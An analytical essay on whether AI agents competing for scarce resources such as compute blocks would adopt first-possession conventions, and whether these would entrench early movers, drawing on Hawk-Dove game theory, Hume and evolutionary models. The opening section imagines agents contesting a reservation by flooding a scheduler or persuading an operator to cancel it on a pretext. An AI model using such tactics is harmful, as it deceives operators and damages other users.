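# Whether First-Possession Rules Among AI Agents Would Lock In the Advantages of Early Movers

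## Why agents would let the first holder keep a contested resource

A first-possession rule is a convention under which whoever already holds a contested resource keeps it and everyone else who wants it yields. People follow one with seats on a train, and biologists call the same pattern in territorial animals the bourgeois strategy. AI agents, which are programs that pursue multi-step tasks and act on their own, can use such a rule to avoid a fight when two of them need something that only one can have. But the rule gives the resource to whoever arrived first, so it might lock in the lead of early movers, the AI systems or developers that acquire resources before their rivals can.

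### One contest over one block of computing time

Suppose two agents working for different companies each need every chip in one cluster from midnight to eight. Neither job can run on half the chips, so the agents cannot split the block. One agent, the holder, already has the reservation. The other, the challenger, can yield by looking for another cluster or waiting a day, or it can fight. It might flood the scheduler with requests, complain repeatedly to the cluster's operator, or persuade the operator to cancel the reservation on a pretext. The holder can respond with the same tactics, and while they fight, the chips sit idle and both jobs run late.

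Game theorists call a contest of this shape a Hawk-Dove game. Write V for the value of the prize and C for the cost of losing a fight, with C greater than V. Two fighters each have an even chance of winning V and of losing C, so each expects (V − C)/2, which is less than nothing. A fighter who meets a yielder takes V, and the yielder gets 0. If both yield, they settle the matter peacefully and each has half a chance of the prize, worth V/2. With V = 2 and C = 4 (think of thousands of dollars), one agent's payoffs are these:

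| | The other side fights | The other side yields |
|---|---|---|
| Fight | (V − C)/2 = −1 | V = 2 |
| Yield | 0 | V/2 = 1 |

Suppose nothing distinguishes the two sides, the resource is worth V = 2, and the loser of a fight suffers damage C = 4. If every agent yielded, a lone fighter would gain 2 every time, and if every agent fought, a lone yielder would get 0 while the fighters averaged −1, so neither pattern can last. Behaviour settles where fighting and yielding earn the same. If the other side fights with probability p, fighting earns 2 − 3p and yielding earns 1 − p, which are equal when p is one half. *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) derives the general result that each side fights with probability V/C. Each agent here then earns an average of 0.5 per contest. Two fighters meet in a quarter of all contests and each fight does 4 in damage, so fighting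 destroys an average of 1 of the 2 that the resource is worth.

If both agents instead base their choice on who already holds the resource, the holder is ready to fight, the challenger yields, and they don't fight. The holder gets 2 and the challenger gets 0. If chance decides the roles, each agent is the holder half the time and averages 1, double what it earned before.

That average assumes that any individual may find itself in either role, as Maynard Smith and Parker state. They add that if animals settled contests by some fixed feature such as skin colour, some animals would usually have the favoured role and others would usually lack it. Arrival order among AI agents could resemble either case. When two agents try to reserve tonight's block, which one gets there first is close to random. But the developer that built the first very large cluster is the same every night, so that kind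 of priority looks much more like a fixed feature.

If the same agent is always the holder, it earns 2 per contest and the other earns 0, which is less than the 0.5 the other earned when nobody followed any rule. An agent that is the holder in a share h of its contests earns 2h, so it gains from the rule only if it holds in more than a quarter of them. This threshold rises as fights become more damaging. If C increases from 4 to 40, agents without a cue fight only one time in twenty, so each already earns 0.95 and must be the holder in more than 47.5% of its contests to gain from the rule. The rule then has less waste to remove, so everyone benefits only if the roles are split almost evenly.

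### Why the losing side still yields

An agent that is always the challenger has a grievance, but it can't do better than yield in any single contest. The holder will fight, so the challenger earns 0 by yielding and −1 by fighting. When the challenger yields, the holder earns 2 by standing firm and 1 by offering to share. Neither gains by changing its behaviour alone.

A challenger cannot get the 0.5 it would earn without the rule by holding out on its own. An agent earns 0.5 only where nobody bases their choice on possession, and a single challenger that refuses to yield under the rule ends up in a fight. With these payoffs, a challenger should contest the block only if it expects the holder to back down more than half the time (in symbols, if the holder fights with a probability below V/C).

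This makes the rule a convention, a pattern of behaviour that each agent prefers to follow as long as the others do, although another pattern, like driving on the right instead of the left, would also have worked. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume gave an early account of property as a convention in *Of the origin of justice and property*. He thought people agree to leave each other in secure possession of what they have without needing to promise it, just as two men rowing a boat pull together without a promise. The rule develops gradually and gains its force from "our repeated experience of the inconveniences of transgressing it". If Hume is right, AI agents could arrive at a first-possession rule without their developers negotiating a treaty, just by learning from repeated contests that holders fight and that challengers who fight back do badly.

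Hume's argument differs from the Hawk-Dove argument in a way that matters for early movers. Hume's person leaves others' goods alone on condition that they leave his alone, which presupposes that both sides have goods. In the Hawk-Dove game, the threat of a losing fight is enough to keep the challenger away, even if the challenger has no goods. When agents alternate between the two roles, both reasons apply, but when one agent holds everything, only the threat deters the others. The threat may also weaken, since C is what a loser would lose, and an agent with nothing may have little to lose. Grafen (1987) argued in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests* that the rule becomes unstable when some individuals can never expect to become holders.

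### Why possession and not some other cue

A cue can prevent fights only if both sides can see it easily and read it the same way. *Asymmetric games* (Maynard Smith, 2012; first published 1982) assumes the second condition in its model, where both contestants know for certain which role they occupy.

Many attractive cues fail this test. Hume, in *Of the rules, which determine property*, considered giving each thing to the person whom it suits best, and conceded that this would be better if it could work. He rejected it because a thing may suit several people at once and because people judge their own case with partiality. The agents in the example would have the same trouble if they tried to decide whose job is more urgent. Each could argue for its own, and a capable language model could do so very well, but they can check a log to see who has the reservation. Hume also gave a psychological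 reason for favoring the first possessor. First possession "always engages the attention most", so anyone who passed it over would struggle to justify picking some later possessor.

Possession is usually clear, but sometimes it is ambiguous. Hume asked when a boar in a snare becomes the hunter's, given that it might still escape. He observed that a man who has run a hare to exhaustion feels robbed if a stranger seizes it, but a man reaching for an apple has no complaint if someone quicker takes it. In his best case, two Greek colonies each sent a messenger to claim a deserted city. The slower runner threw his spear into the gates before his rival arrived, and Hume could find no principle to decide between them. Similar ambiguities arise in computing when an agent has reserved a block but not paid for it, or when two requests reach two servers in the same second, before the servers have compared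 records.

Maynard Smith and Parker identified this kind of error as the reason fights return, since both agents can judge that they have the favoured role and escalate. In the example, if both agents believe they are the holder in a share e of contests, they fight in those contests and get −1 each, which lowers the average payoff from 1 to 1 − 2e. The rule still gives a higher average payoff than having no cue until e reaches a quarter.

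Nothing so far favours the holder over the newcomer. Under the reverse rule, the newcomer takes the resource and the holder gives it up. The newcomer gets 2, the holder gets 0, nobody fights, and agents who alternate between roles average 1. On the payoff table, the two rules are equally good and equally stable. Maynard Smith and Parker found such a pair of opposite solutions in most of the contests they examined, including one in which nobody gets hurt and whoever waits longer wins. That contest probably fits software better than the one with injuries. One side is prepared to wait longer than the prize is worth, the other leaves at once, and the arithmetic is the same whichever side is the holder.

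So something outside the payoff table has to break the tie. To show that even an irrelevant cue can settle a contest, Maynard Smith and Parker built their basic case around one that affects neither the value of the prize nor anyone's chance of winning a fight, though they admitted they could name no real example. Real holders usually have slightly more at stake. An animal has explored its territory and built a nest there, and an agent has copied its data onto the cluster and would have to copy it off again. For the waiting contest, Maynard Smith and Parker proved that if holders value the prize even slightly more, the usual starting point, a population that ignores roles, can drift into letting holders win but not into letting newcomers win, though the newcomer rule would survive if it were already in place.

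The newcomer rule also has a practical problem. An agent that takes the block becomes its holder and must surrender it to the next arrival, so if challengers arrived every hour, no eight-hour job would ever finish. For the same reason, no early mover could keep anything for long. Early movers' advantage therefore comes from the particular convention agents adopt, since peace between agents does not by itself require that early arrivals win.

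### Possession as a shared signal

Game theorists call this kind of arrangement a correlated equilibrium. Each player sees a signal before choosing and follows it, and no player would gain by ignoring its signal while the others follow theirs. Robert Aumann introduced the idea in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (1974). The first-possession rule is a simple case in which the signal is whether the player holds the resource.

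Besides helping players choose between outcomes they could have reached anyway, signals can make new outcomes possible. In their review of Aumann's *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, Forges and Ray (2024) describe an example in which a device picks one of three outputs at random and gives each of two players only partial information about the result. Both players then do best by following a simple rule based on that information, and each expects a payoff of 5. Without the device, the most they could each expect from any stable pattern of play is 4⅔.

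A later result seems at first encouraging for coordination among AI agents. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) proved that players must end up in a correlated equilibrium if two conditions hold. First, each player is rational, in the sense that it maximises its expected payoff given its beliefs, and everyone knows this, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Second, the players' beliefs differ only because their information differs.

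The theorem does not determine which one, however. Letting the holder keep the block qualifies, but so do letting the newcomer take it, holding a lottery, taking turns, and the wasteful pattern in which each side fights half the time. Rationality alone therefore cannot explain why agents would adopt first possession in particular. That depends on the considerations above, such as how easily both sides can see the cue and where the population started. The theorem's condition on beliefs may also fail here. Two copies of one model may well meet it, but agents that rival developers trained on different data, for different customers, may disagree for reasons that go beyond what each has observed, and then the theorem does not apply.

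### Does the rule last, does the holder's lead last, and does the lead grow?

Lock-in means that a rule, or an advantage under a rule, persists after its original cause has gone. The term covers three questions about first possession that need separate answers: whether agents keep following the rule, whether a particular holder keeps its advantage under the rule, and whether that advantage grows.

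A first-possession rule can last even if no holder keeps its advantage. Grafen discusses the speckled wood butterfly, which occupies patches of sunlight on the forest floor. The butterflies may well defer to whichever of them is already in a patch, but the owner may have nothing two hours later, because the sun has moved and the patch is gone. New patches keep appearing for others to claim. A reservation that ends at eight in the morning works in much the same way, provided that the next day's block really is open to everyone. Whether the rule creates a lasting advantage depends on role persistence, the likelihood that today's holder will also be the holder in later contests.

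A holder's advantage can also last without the rule. Grafen separates "respect for ownership", where challengers back away because they follow a convention, from "respect for owners", where they back away because the owner would beat them. An observer cannot easily tell the two apart. A developer with ten times its rivals' computing power might keep every block it holds because its rivals would lose a fight. If all agents dropped the first-possession rule, that developer would lose very little.

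Hume thought that people founding a society would naturally divide its goods by letting everyone keep whatever he already had. But he wrote that nothing would be "more pernicious" than to follow this rule constantly, since it would rule out restitution and reward every injustice. Once society exists, he wanted title to come from other sources, including first possession and, where the origins of a claim have become obscure, long possession. Title by long possession is lock-in in the strict sense, since the holder keeps the thing because he has had it for so long, even though nobody can any longer say why he should have it.

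A permanent holder's lead grows even if its position never improves. If it gets 2 per contest and its rival gets 0, it is 200 ahead after a hundred contests, but its edge in the next contest is the same as in the first. The advantage grows in a stronger sense when holding one resource makes it easier to get the next. The company whose job finishes overnight earns money from the result and uses it to reserve two blocks instead of one. The first-possession rule, applied to one block at a time, does not itself create this kind of growth, but Hume's further rule of accession does. Under that rule, the fruit of a person's garden and the offspring of his cattle belong to him before he touches them, so possessions produce further possessions.

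The effect of a first-possession rule also depends on how much a single claim covers. Hume remarked that a man who lands on a small uninhabited island counts as the owner of all of it, but on an island the size of Great Britain he owns only the ground he occupies. A large colony, however, counts as the owner of the whole larger island as soon as it lands. A developer that can send out thousands of agents is more like the colony than the lone man.

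## Evolutionary theory: what happens when the same agents are always the holders

A first-possession rule leaves everyone better off if each agent is the holder in about half of its contests. Maynard Smith and Parker rely on that condition twice. They first assume that the genes behind an animal's fighting behaviour are independent of the genes that make it more likely to be an owner, such as genes for maturing early. Later, they explain that a population that follows the rule can resist individuals that ignore it because its members do well against each other, "since they win half the contests they engage in", and never get into a long one. Other models often make the same assumption. *Pairwise interact-and-imitate dynamics*, a paper on how strategies spread by imitation, calls an even chance of being the owner "the standard assumption".

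The assumption that each agent is equally likely to be the holder could be true of every AI agent even if one company gets most of the resources. Suppose one developer runs 900 copies of its agent and a rival runs 100, and every copy is equally likely to reach a free block of computing time first. When copies from the two sides meet, each is the holder half the time, but the larger developer ends up with about 90% of the blocks.

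This happens because an agent's block benefits whoever deployed the agent, whereas a butterfly's patch of sunlight benefits the butterfly. Human possession often works like the agent's. Hartley (2019), in *The continuing evolution of ownership*, points out that people seldom keep what they take from the environment. They usually pass it to others in their community, to whoever is in command or to someone with a contractual title. So the roles that matter for lock-in are those of the developers and customers behind the agents.

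### How quickly an early start fades

A small model shows how much depends on role persistence. It is an illustration made up for this purpose, not a result from the literature, and its numbers are arbitrary. Agents A and B both want one resource and both follow the first-possession rule without exception. In each period there is a probability d that the resource comes free, for instance because a lease ends. When it does, A reclaims it with probability s, and otherwise B gets it. If A holds the resource at the start, its chance of holding it after t periods is

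s + (1 − s)(1 − d)^t

With probability (1 − d)^t the resource has never come free, so A still has it. If it has come free, A has it now only if A won the most recent release, which happens with probability s. As t grows, A's chance of having the resource falls towards s, its long-run chance no matter who held the resource first. The second term, (1 − s)(1 − d)^t, is the advantage A gets from its early start.

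With d = 0.1 and s = 0.5, A begins 50 percentage points above its long-run share. Half of that edge is gone after about 7 periods, and only 5 points remain after 22. In total, the early start gives A five more periods of possession than its long-run share would. The edge lasts longer in calendar time when periods are longer. For a reservation that ends every morning, it is gone by the next night, while for a power contract with a 5% chance of lapsing each year, half of it remains after 13 years.

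By contrast, if A is faster at reaching free resources and s is 0.8, A holds the resource 80% of the time in the long run, even if B had it first. B holds it 20% of the time, which is less than the 25% an agent needs to gain from the rule when V = 2 and C = 4. A's advantage lasts as long as A stays faster, and a latecomer with the same speed would have done equally well.

Holding the resource may also help an agent win it back. An incumbent knows the site, has its data there and sees the renewal notice first. Suppose two agents compete, and whichever held the resource last recaptures it with probability 0.9. Each agent still holds the resource half the time in the long run, but the early advantage takes about three periods to halve.

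| Chance that the last holder recaptures the resource | Periods until half the early edge has gone | Extra periods of possession from starting first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 34 | 25 |
| 0.99 | 346 | 250 |
| 1 | never | no limit |

The edge becomes permanent only in the last row, where the last holder never fails. But a less extreme assumption also produces a permanent holder, provided that the advantage grows each time the holder keeps the resource. Suppose a new holder has a one-half chance of losing the resource at the first release, a one-quarter chance at the second if it still holds it, a one-eighth chance at the third, and so on, with the count starting again whenever the resource changes hands. A new holder then has a 29% chance of never losing the resource. Eventually one of the agents keeps it permanently, and there is about a 58% chance that this is the agent that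 held it first.

So arriving early gives only a temporary advantage by itself. Being faster than other agents gives an advantage that lasts as long as the difference in speed does. A self-reinforcing advantage leads to permanent possession, though not always by the first agent to arrive.

### Agents with nothing to lose

In this model B keeps yielding however rarely it gets the resource. Grafen argued in 1987 that a real animal in B's position would stop yielding. He did not dispute Maynard Smith and Parker's result that the rule is stable when the value V of the prize is less than the harm C from losing a fight. He objected to treating V and C as fixed, because both measure differences in an animal's expected future offspring and both depend on what the rest of the population does.

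When everyone respects ownership, an animal that wins a territory keeps it for a long time, so V goes up. C, the loss from being defeated, is the difference between the future an animal has if it retreats and the future it has if it fights and loses. If only territory holders breed and territories rarely fall vacant, an animal that retreats has almost no future to protect, so it loses very little even if it dies fighting. As vacancies become rarer, C falls towards zero, so V must eventually stop being less than C, and intruders start to fight. Grafen named this the desperado effect.

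Suppose a challenger's future business is worth 4 units of money if it yields tonight. If it fights and wins, it gains another 2, but if it loses, the cluster's operator closes its account and the business is worth 0. Fighting gives an even chance of 6 or 0, which averages 3, so it yields. Now suppose the rule has shut this challenger out night after night until its future business is worth only 0.5. Fighting now gives an even chance of 2.5 or 0, which averages 1.25, so it fights for the same prize because it has less to lose.

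The challenger may attack even if the holder is stronger. With 0.5 to lose, it should fight if its chance of winning is above one in five, and with 0.1 to lose, above about one in twenty. Grafen similarly concluded that animal intruders with no other prospects will attack even an owner that is the better fighter, so owners have to fight for their territories and can't rely on display.

The argument holds only if territories last for some time, breeding requires a territory, and vacancies are rare. Grafen thought that small departures from these conditions would make only a small difference. He concluded that animals can settle contests by ownership only when the outcome is not very important to them. Male lions may respect each other's claims to a single female because there will be other females. But he expected real fights over long-term territories, with the total fitness lost roughly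 proportional to the number of animals left without one.

Maynard Smith and Parker noticed part of this in 1976. They expected more fighting where the loser of a territorial contest had little chance of finding another territory, but were unsure whether this held in nature. Male red grouse that fail to get a territory usually die over the winter, and more aggressive males get larger territories. Yet Maynard Smith and Parker found no obvious risk of injury that kept aggression from rising indefinitely.

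*Evolutionary routes to stable ownership* (2016) reaches a similar conclusion to Grafen's model without assuming that anyone is destitute. It analyses contests between equally strong individuals who leave each other's possessions alone but retaliate if attacked. This restraint is stable when the ratio between the two sides' holdings is fairly low, but it breaks down when the ratio is high enough.

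#### Seniority among agents that do not die

Grafen extended the argument to every cue that leaves some individuals permanently on the losing side, and called such cues divisive. Adult body size is divisive because the smallest adult will always be the smallest. Age is not divisive if the older animal wins, because a young animal that yields today will be old one day, and it would lose that future if it were killed in a fight. A rule that favoured the young would fail, because an old animal would lose every contest for the rest of its life.

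A queue among AI agents works like deference to age, since an agent that waits gets its turn. A rule that always favoured the newest model would work like deference to youth, because an older model has nothing more to gain from obeying once a successor appears. Seniority among developers would work like deference to size, even though it is based on age. Deference to age works among animals because the old die and the young take their places. But the oldest developer stays the oldest until it closes, so a rule that favoured it would give later entrants no future turn to wait for.

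#### Whether AI agents would be desperate

Two of Grafen's three conditions could easily hold for AI. Contracts for power and data centres run for years, and free capacity may be scarce, although new construction creates vacancies, which does not happen in a wood full of birds. The condition about breeding is harder to apply. An agent doesn't need to reproduce, and a program that fails to get a block of chips tonight can wait without harm. But the developer behind it may not be able to wait. If it cannot train its next model, it may go out of business, which puts it in a position close to that of a bird without a territory.

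Copying could make fights more likely. An operator can restart a defeated agent from the same files within seconds, whereas an animal killed in a fight is gone. If agents weighed only what happens to the individual copy, C, the harm from losing a fight, would be close to zero for all of them, and they might fight even when their developers were doing well. But most agents act for someone who has a lot to lose. A bank whose agent sabotaged a shared scheduler might lose its account there and end up in court.

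The desperado effect therefore depends on the assets and reputation of the company behind the agent, and on whether the agent's training and instructions make it take them into account. A start-up close to bankruptcy, with no reputation to protect, is the most likely to act as a desperado, while an established company that is late to one resource is unlikely to.

### When fighting changes the number of challengers

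Grafen showed that in a population where everyone respects ownership, an intruder shut out of territory would do better to fight. If many intruders fight, however, some of them die, and the survivors have fewer rivals for the next vacancy. Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006) model this feedback in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*. They call their model self-consistent because the value of a territory and the number of challengers follow from how the animals behave, whereas earlier models fixed the payoffs in advance.

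In the model, each territory holder produces one offspring per unit of time. The offspring become challengers without a territory, who wait for a holder to die or try to push one out. Each challenger inspects v occupied territories per unit of time. Holders are ready to fight with probability x and challengers with probability y, and if both are ready, they fight and the loser dies with probability k. If holders and challengers also die from other causes at rates m_h and m_c, the number of challengers per territory settles at

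n = (1 − m_h) / (m_c + vkxy)

One of the paper's cases sets both death rates at 0.5, v = 10 and k = 0.5. If challengers never fight, the formula gives one challenger per territory. If they all fight, it gives one challenger for every eleven territories, and a surviving challenger finds vacancies sixteen times as fast. Waiting therefore becomes more attractive relative to fighting as other challengers fight more often.

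In this case the population settles between the two extremes. Holders always defend, while challengers sometimes attack and sometimes leave, a pattern Kokko and colleagues call partial respect. When fighting thins out the challengers, a territory becomes safer and more valuable, so holders have even more reason to defend it.

Kokko and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of parameters and started every population from a state in which everyone fought. Fighting continued in 398 cases, full or partial respect for ownership evolved in 592, and the reverse rule, under which holders retreat and newcomers move in, evolved in 10. These counts depend on the parameter ranges, so they are not estimates of how common each pattern is in nature. The results show that respect for ownership can evolve without any difference in strength between holders and challengers, but often does not.

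Full respect is stable when fighting is dangerous and holders often die from other causes. Endless fighting is stable when challengers die quickly, holders live long and challengers find few territories to inspect. Under full respect, the share of newcomers who ever get a territory equals the holders' death rate, m_h, because each territory produces one newcomer and frees m_h places per unit of time. If m_h is 0.5, half of newcomers become holders, and if it is 0.01, one in a hundred does. The first-possession rule is therefore most secure where holders don't last. If a holder could stay for ever, others would lose their main reason to leave it in peace.

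This is the strongest argument from evolutionary theory against permanent lock-in through a first-possession rule alone. The early mover could still come out ahead, because agents would fight openly if the rule collapsed, and a developer with more computing power may win most of the fights. Kokko and colleagues examined a version of the model in which strong animals always beat weak ones. In one example, 94% of holders were strong, against 48% of challengers, so the animals in possession were mostly those that would have won anyway. Differences in strength also made challengers more cautious. They fought in about 23% of encounters, compared with about 40% when all the animals were equally strong.

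The feedback from deaths to the number of challengers may be missing among AI agents. If an operator restarts every agent that loses a fight, fighting doesn't reduce the number of challengers, and a challenger that waits gains nothing when others fight. New challengers also need not come from existing holders, as offspring do in the model, because investors can fund a developer that owns no chips. A similar feedback would exist if fights cost money and drove some developers out of the market, but it would act only as fast as developers went bankrupt. Turnover among holders is easier to reproduce, because expiring leases have the same effect as m_h and an operator can choose how quickly they expire.

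### Is ownership a convention at all?

Biologists have disagreed about whether animals respect ownership itself. If possession is only an arbitrary cue, the reverse rule, in which owners yield to intruders, should be about as common. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* describes that rule as almost nonexistent in nature and finds no satisfactory explanation for its rarity within the symmetrical game. Explaining it requires a difference between owners and intruders, for instance that owners value the property more.

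By 2006 many biologists had concluded that such differences fully explained respect for ownership. Close study of a species usually showed that owners were stronger, were warmer or had more at stake, so a convention seemed unnecessary. Kokko and colleagues disagreed, partly because their model produced respect without any such difference. They also knew of only two species in which holders systematically retreat, a social spider and a captive fish. That pattern evolved in 10 of their 1,000 cases, and in those 10, holders died from causes other than fighting at an average of 44 times the rate of challengers, which is hard to imagine in a real population.

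Their other reason was that most field studies record who wins fights, while a convention works by preventing fights. One study of cichlid fish left out every encounter in which the intruder retreated, and those made up 95% of the total. Counting only the fights makes strength look more important than it is. Researchers can also see deference where there is none. Grafen pointed out that an animal searching for an empty territory has to approach occupied ones and then leave, and that an animal choosing whom to attack will first test several owners. An operator who reads a log full of withdrawn requests for chips could make the same mistake, since an agent that checks every cluster for free space produces many withdrawals without respecting anyone's claim.

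A rule is a convention only if a different rule would also have worked. In the model of Kokko and colleagues, the reverse rule, under which holders give way to challengers, is stable whenever full respect for possession is. But the reverse rule seldom evolved in populations that began with everyone fighting. First possession can therefore be a convention without having arisen by chance. It is an open question whether the same pressures would push AI agents away from the reverse rule.

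Deaths of holders and challengers will not directly favor first possession over the reverse rule, in which the holder yields to the challenger, but repeated meetings might. Two agents that need the same cluster tonight will probably need it again tomorrow, and under the reverse rule they would swap places and move their data each time. In models where the same pair may meet again and each handover involves some loss, first possession becomes the only stable convention once further meetings are likely enough and fights are damaging enough. Below those thresholds, the reverse rule can survive even though it is inefficient. Developers, unlike natural selection, can write either rule into their agents from the start.

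Respect might also come from what intruders learn about particular owners, rather than from the cue of possession. *Punish the thief* reports simulations that began with owners who did not defend their property and ran for 20,000 generations, with ten runs for each setting. When intruders could not adjust to how aggressive an owner was, ownership evolved only if fighting reduced fitness very little. If fighting reduced fitness more, owners gave up defending and theft was common. When intruders could evolve the ability to adjust, they did. Owners then defended strongly, and theft fell to very low levels even if fighting greatly reduced fitness.

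AI agents should be good at this kind of adjustment, since they can read records of past disputes. Copies of one agent will react to a challenge in much the same way, so every potential challenger can learn from a single fight what to expect from all of them. A developer with a large fleet can therefore earn a reputation for resistance with one hard-fought dispute, while a small rival has to fight just as hard to protect a single block.

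## The mathematics of which conventions survive in the long run

No agent gains by breaking the first-possession rule ("holder keeps") or its reverse ("newcomer takes") alone, so both pass biologists' usual test of whether a few deviators could spread through a population that follows the rule. Foster and Young (1990) argued in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* that this test misses the effect of repeated random disturbances. A convention that survives three simultaneous deviations may not survive thirty, and thirty will eventually occur together by chance.

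Another kind of stability applies when members of a population occasionally deviate from the prevailing convention. A convention is stochastically stable if the share of time the population spends under it does not shrink to zero as deviations become rarer and rarer. Usually only one convention is stochastically stable, and when deviations are rare the population follows it almost all the time.

The starting point does not affect these long-run shares. If AI agents behaved like this, early systems could decide which convention came first but not which one prevailed in the end. Naidu, Hwang and Bowles, in *The Evolution of Egalitarian Socio-Linguistic Conventions*, draw the same conclusion about forms of address. In their model, a population never gets permanently locked into one language, but it can stay with one for a very long time before switching.

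### How errors move a population between conventions

*The Evolution of Conventions* (Young 1993) showed that agents can reach a convention with very little reasoning and without knowing what other agents know. Each agent sees an incomplete record of what others did in the past, picks the action that does best against that record, and occasionally makes a mistake.

Suppose a public log holds the last 100 contests over blocks of computing time, and each agent reads 20 of them at random. Everyone has followed "holder keeps" so far, so a challenger that checks the log finds 20 holders who were ready to fight, and yields. Then one challenger fights by mistake, perhaps because a request timed out and it sent five more. A holder that sees one such fight in its sample of 20 still does not give way, and after 100 more contests the entry drops out of the log.

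But sometimes many challengers fight by mistake within a short time. If enough of them do, some holders will draw samples with so many fights that their best reply is to yield. The log records their yielding too. Challengers who read it start to fight because fighting is now their best reply, and the change then continues without further errors.

A convention's resistance is the smallest share of deviating agents that can set off a switch to another convention. If agents err once in a hundred contests, each additional error needed for a switch makes the switch roughly a hundred times rarer. In the long run, a population with two conventions therefore spends nearly all its time under the one with the higher resistance. *Social Norms* (Young 2007) adds that switches are quick compared with the periods between them, and that separate societies can follow different conventions at the same time.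 Two cloud marketplaces could likewise have opposite possession rules for years.

The convention that lasts need not be the one with the highest payoff. Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, studied games with two strategies and two conventions in which both players choose the same strategy. In large populations, continuing mutations favour the risk-dominant convention, the one whose strategy does better against an opponent equally likely to choose either. Young's example is money that people can also wear as jewellery. Suppose commodity 1 is worth 5 to each person as money if both people use it, and 1 as jewellery, while commodity 2 is worth 1 as money and 4 as jewellery. Everyone would be better off using commodity 1, with 6 each instead of 5. The population still settles on commodity 2, because most of its value is as jewellery, which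 does not depend on what anyone else uses.

### Two possession rules with the same resistance

Under a convention in the Hawk-Dove game, the two sides always act differently. That theorem therefore cannot settle which possession rule lasts, and a model of possession has to treat the two roles separately. In *Memory Retrieval and Harshness of Conflict in the Hawk-Dove Game*, a University of Florence working paper, Bilancini, Boncinelli and colleagues (2021) analyse contests between a blue group and a green group, each of which samples the other's past moves. If blue stands for holders and green for challengers, their model can be used to compare the two possession rules.

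As in a single contest, fighting is better than yielding only when the other side fights with a probability below V/C. Each agent estimates that probability from its sample of the other side's moves, so it fights if the share of fights in the sample is below V/C and yields if it is above.

Errors can end "holder keeps" in two ways. Challengers may fight by mistake so often that holders begin to yield, which takes a share V/C of fights in a holder's sample. Or holders may yield by mistake so often that challengers begin to fight, which takes a share 1 − V/C of yields in a challenger's sample. Whichever is easier sets the resistance:

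resistance of "holder keeps" = the smaller of V/C and 1 − V/C

"Newcomer takes" can end if holders mistakenly fight often enough that newcomers start to yield, or if newcomers mistakenly yield often enough that holders start to fight. The thresholds are again V/C and 1 − V/C, so the two rules have the same resistance and the theory does not predict which one survives. Bilancini and colleagues find the same tie whenever both groups have equal stakes and equal sample sizes.

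With V = 2 and C = 4, each rule has a resistance of 0.5, the highest possible value, and switching rules takes ten errors in a sample of twenty. Both rules are easier to replace when fights do more damage. With C = 40, the resistance is 0.05, so one mistaken fight in a sample of twenty can be enough to make a holder give way.

This result rests on the strong assumptions that agents make errors equally often, however much they lose by them and whichever convention they prefer, and that holders and challengers are separate roles with separate records. The formula does not include how often any particular agent is the holder, so the rule has the same resistance when the roles rotate every night as when one developer holds every block. A finding that the rule would last therefore does not show whether its early beneficiaries would keep their lead.

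#### When the holder has more at stake

Now suppose the block is worth 1.5 to the holder, which has already copied its data there, and 1 to the challenger, while either side still loses 4 if it is defeated in a fight. Holders yield once fights make up more than 1.5/4 of their samples, and challengers once fights make up more than 1/4 of theirs.

| Rule that errors must end | Errors by the side that yields, which fights instead | Errors by the side that fights, which yields instead | Resistance |
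|---|---|---|---|
| Holder keeps | 1.5/4 = 0.375 | 1 − 1/4 = 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Newcomer takes | 1/4 = 0.25 | 1 − 1.5/4 = 0.625 | 0.25 |

"Holder keeps" has the higher resistance, so the population follows it most of the time in the long run. Maynard Smith and Parker showed that when a resource is worth slightly more to its holder, it is hard for a rule favoring newcomers to arise. In this model, such a rule eventually gives way even if it is already in place.

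In a sample of 40, ending "holder keeps" requires 15 errors and ending "newcomer takes" requires 10. If agents err once in a hundred contests, those five extra errors make the first change about ten billion times rarer than the second, before allowing for the many orders in which errors can arrive. A gap this large depends on errors being very rare. *Long-run behavior of games with many players* reviews models in which selection depends on both the number of players and the level of noise, and in some games with three strategies a stochastically stable strategy can be one that agents hardly ever play. The calculation is a better guide to which rule is favored than to how common each rule would be among a million agents that err fairly often.

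Long-run pressure can also work against holders. Bilancini and colleagues show that when both sides have samples of the same size, the convention that favours the side with the higher ratio of V to C is always stochastically stable. Grafen's desperado is a challenger with a low C. Suppose a developer that never gets a block has so little business left that losing a fight costs it 2 instead of 4. Its ratio is then 0.5, so the resistance of "newcomer takes" rises to 0.5 while that of "holder keeps" stays at 0.375, and the long-run prediction switches to "newcomer takes". In this example, the switch happens once the challengers' cost of losing falls below about 2.67, because that low cost then outweighs the holders' larger stake.

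### Why the prediction changes when the prize can be divided

Conventions for dividing a prize behave differently from possession rules. Young's 2007 article gives an example in which principals and agents, such as landlords and tenants, must agree on one of three contracts. Contract A gives the principal 5 and the agent 1, B gives each side 3, and C gives the principal 1 and the agent 5. If the sides name different contracts, both get nothing.

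Under contract A the agent gets only 1, so it has little to lose by holding out for C, which would give it 5. If one principal in six offers C by mistake, holding out does as well on average as accepting A, so that share of errors is enough to end A. Ending B takes errors by three agents in eight, because a principal already gets 3 under B and will risk it for 5 only if the chance of success is high enough. In a sample of 24, four errors can end A or C, while ending B takes nine. The population therefore spends most of its time under B, although all three contracts create the same total.

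Young (1996), in *Social Coordination and Social Change*, applied the same numbers to property in marriage, where the options were ownership by the husband, ownership by the wife and joint ownership. Joint ownership was the stochastically stable arrangement. He warned against taking the result too literally but thought the reason was sound, since it takes few shocks to make a side that is badly off under a convention try something else. His general theorem covers any number of groups that have to agree on a rule. If each group's satisfaction is measured as a fraction of the best it could get under any available rule, the process favours rules that waste nothing and come close to making the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible.

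In related models with uniform errors, two sides that can share a resource in any proportion settle on the division that maximises the product of their payoffs, which is half each if both value every unit equally. These models describe an equity norm, a convention under which both sides expect and receive equal shares, and could well apply to AI agents dividing a budget or the capacity of a network link.

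The result does not carry over to a block that only one job can use. Joint ownership wins in Young's example because it is one of the options. Without that option, contract B, A and C each have a resistance of one sixth, and the theory does not select between them, just as it does not select between "holder keeps" and "newcomer takes". In the Hawk-Dove game both sides can yield and get V/2 each, but this is not a convention, because each would do better by fighting an opponent that yields.

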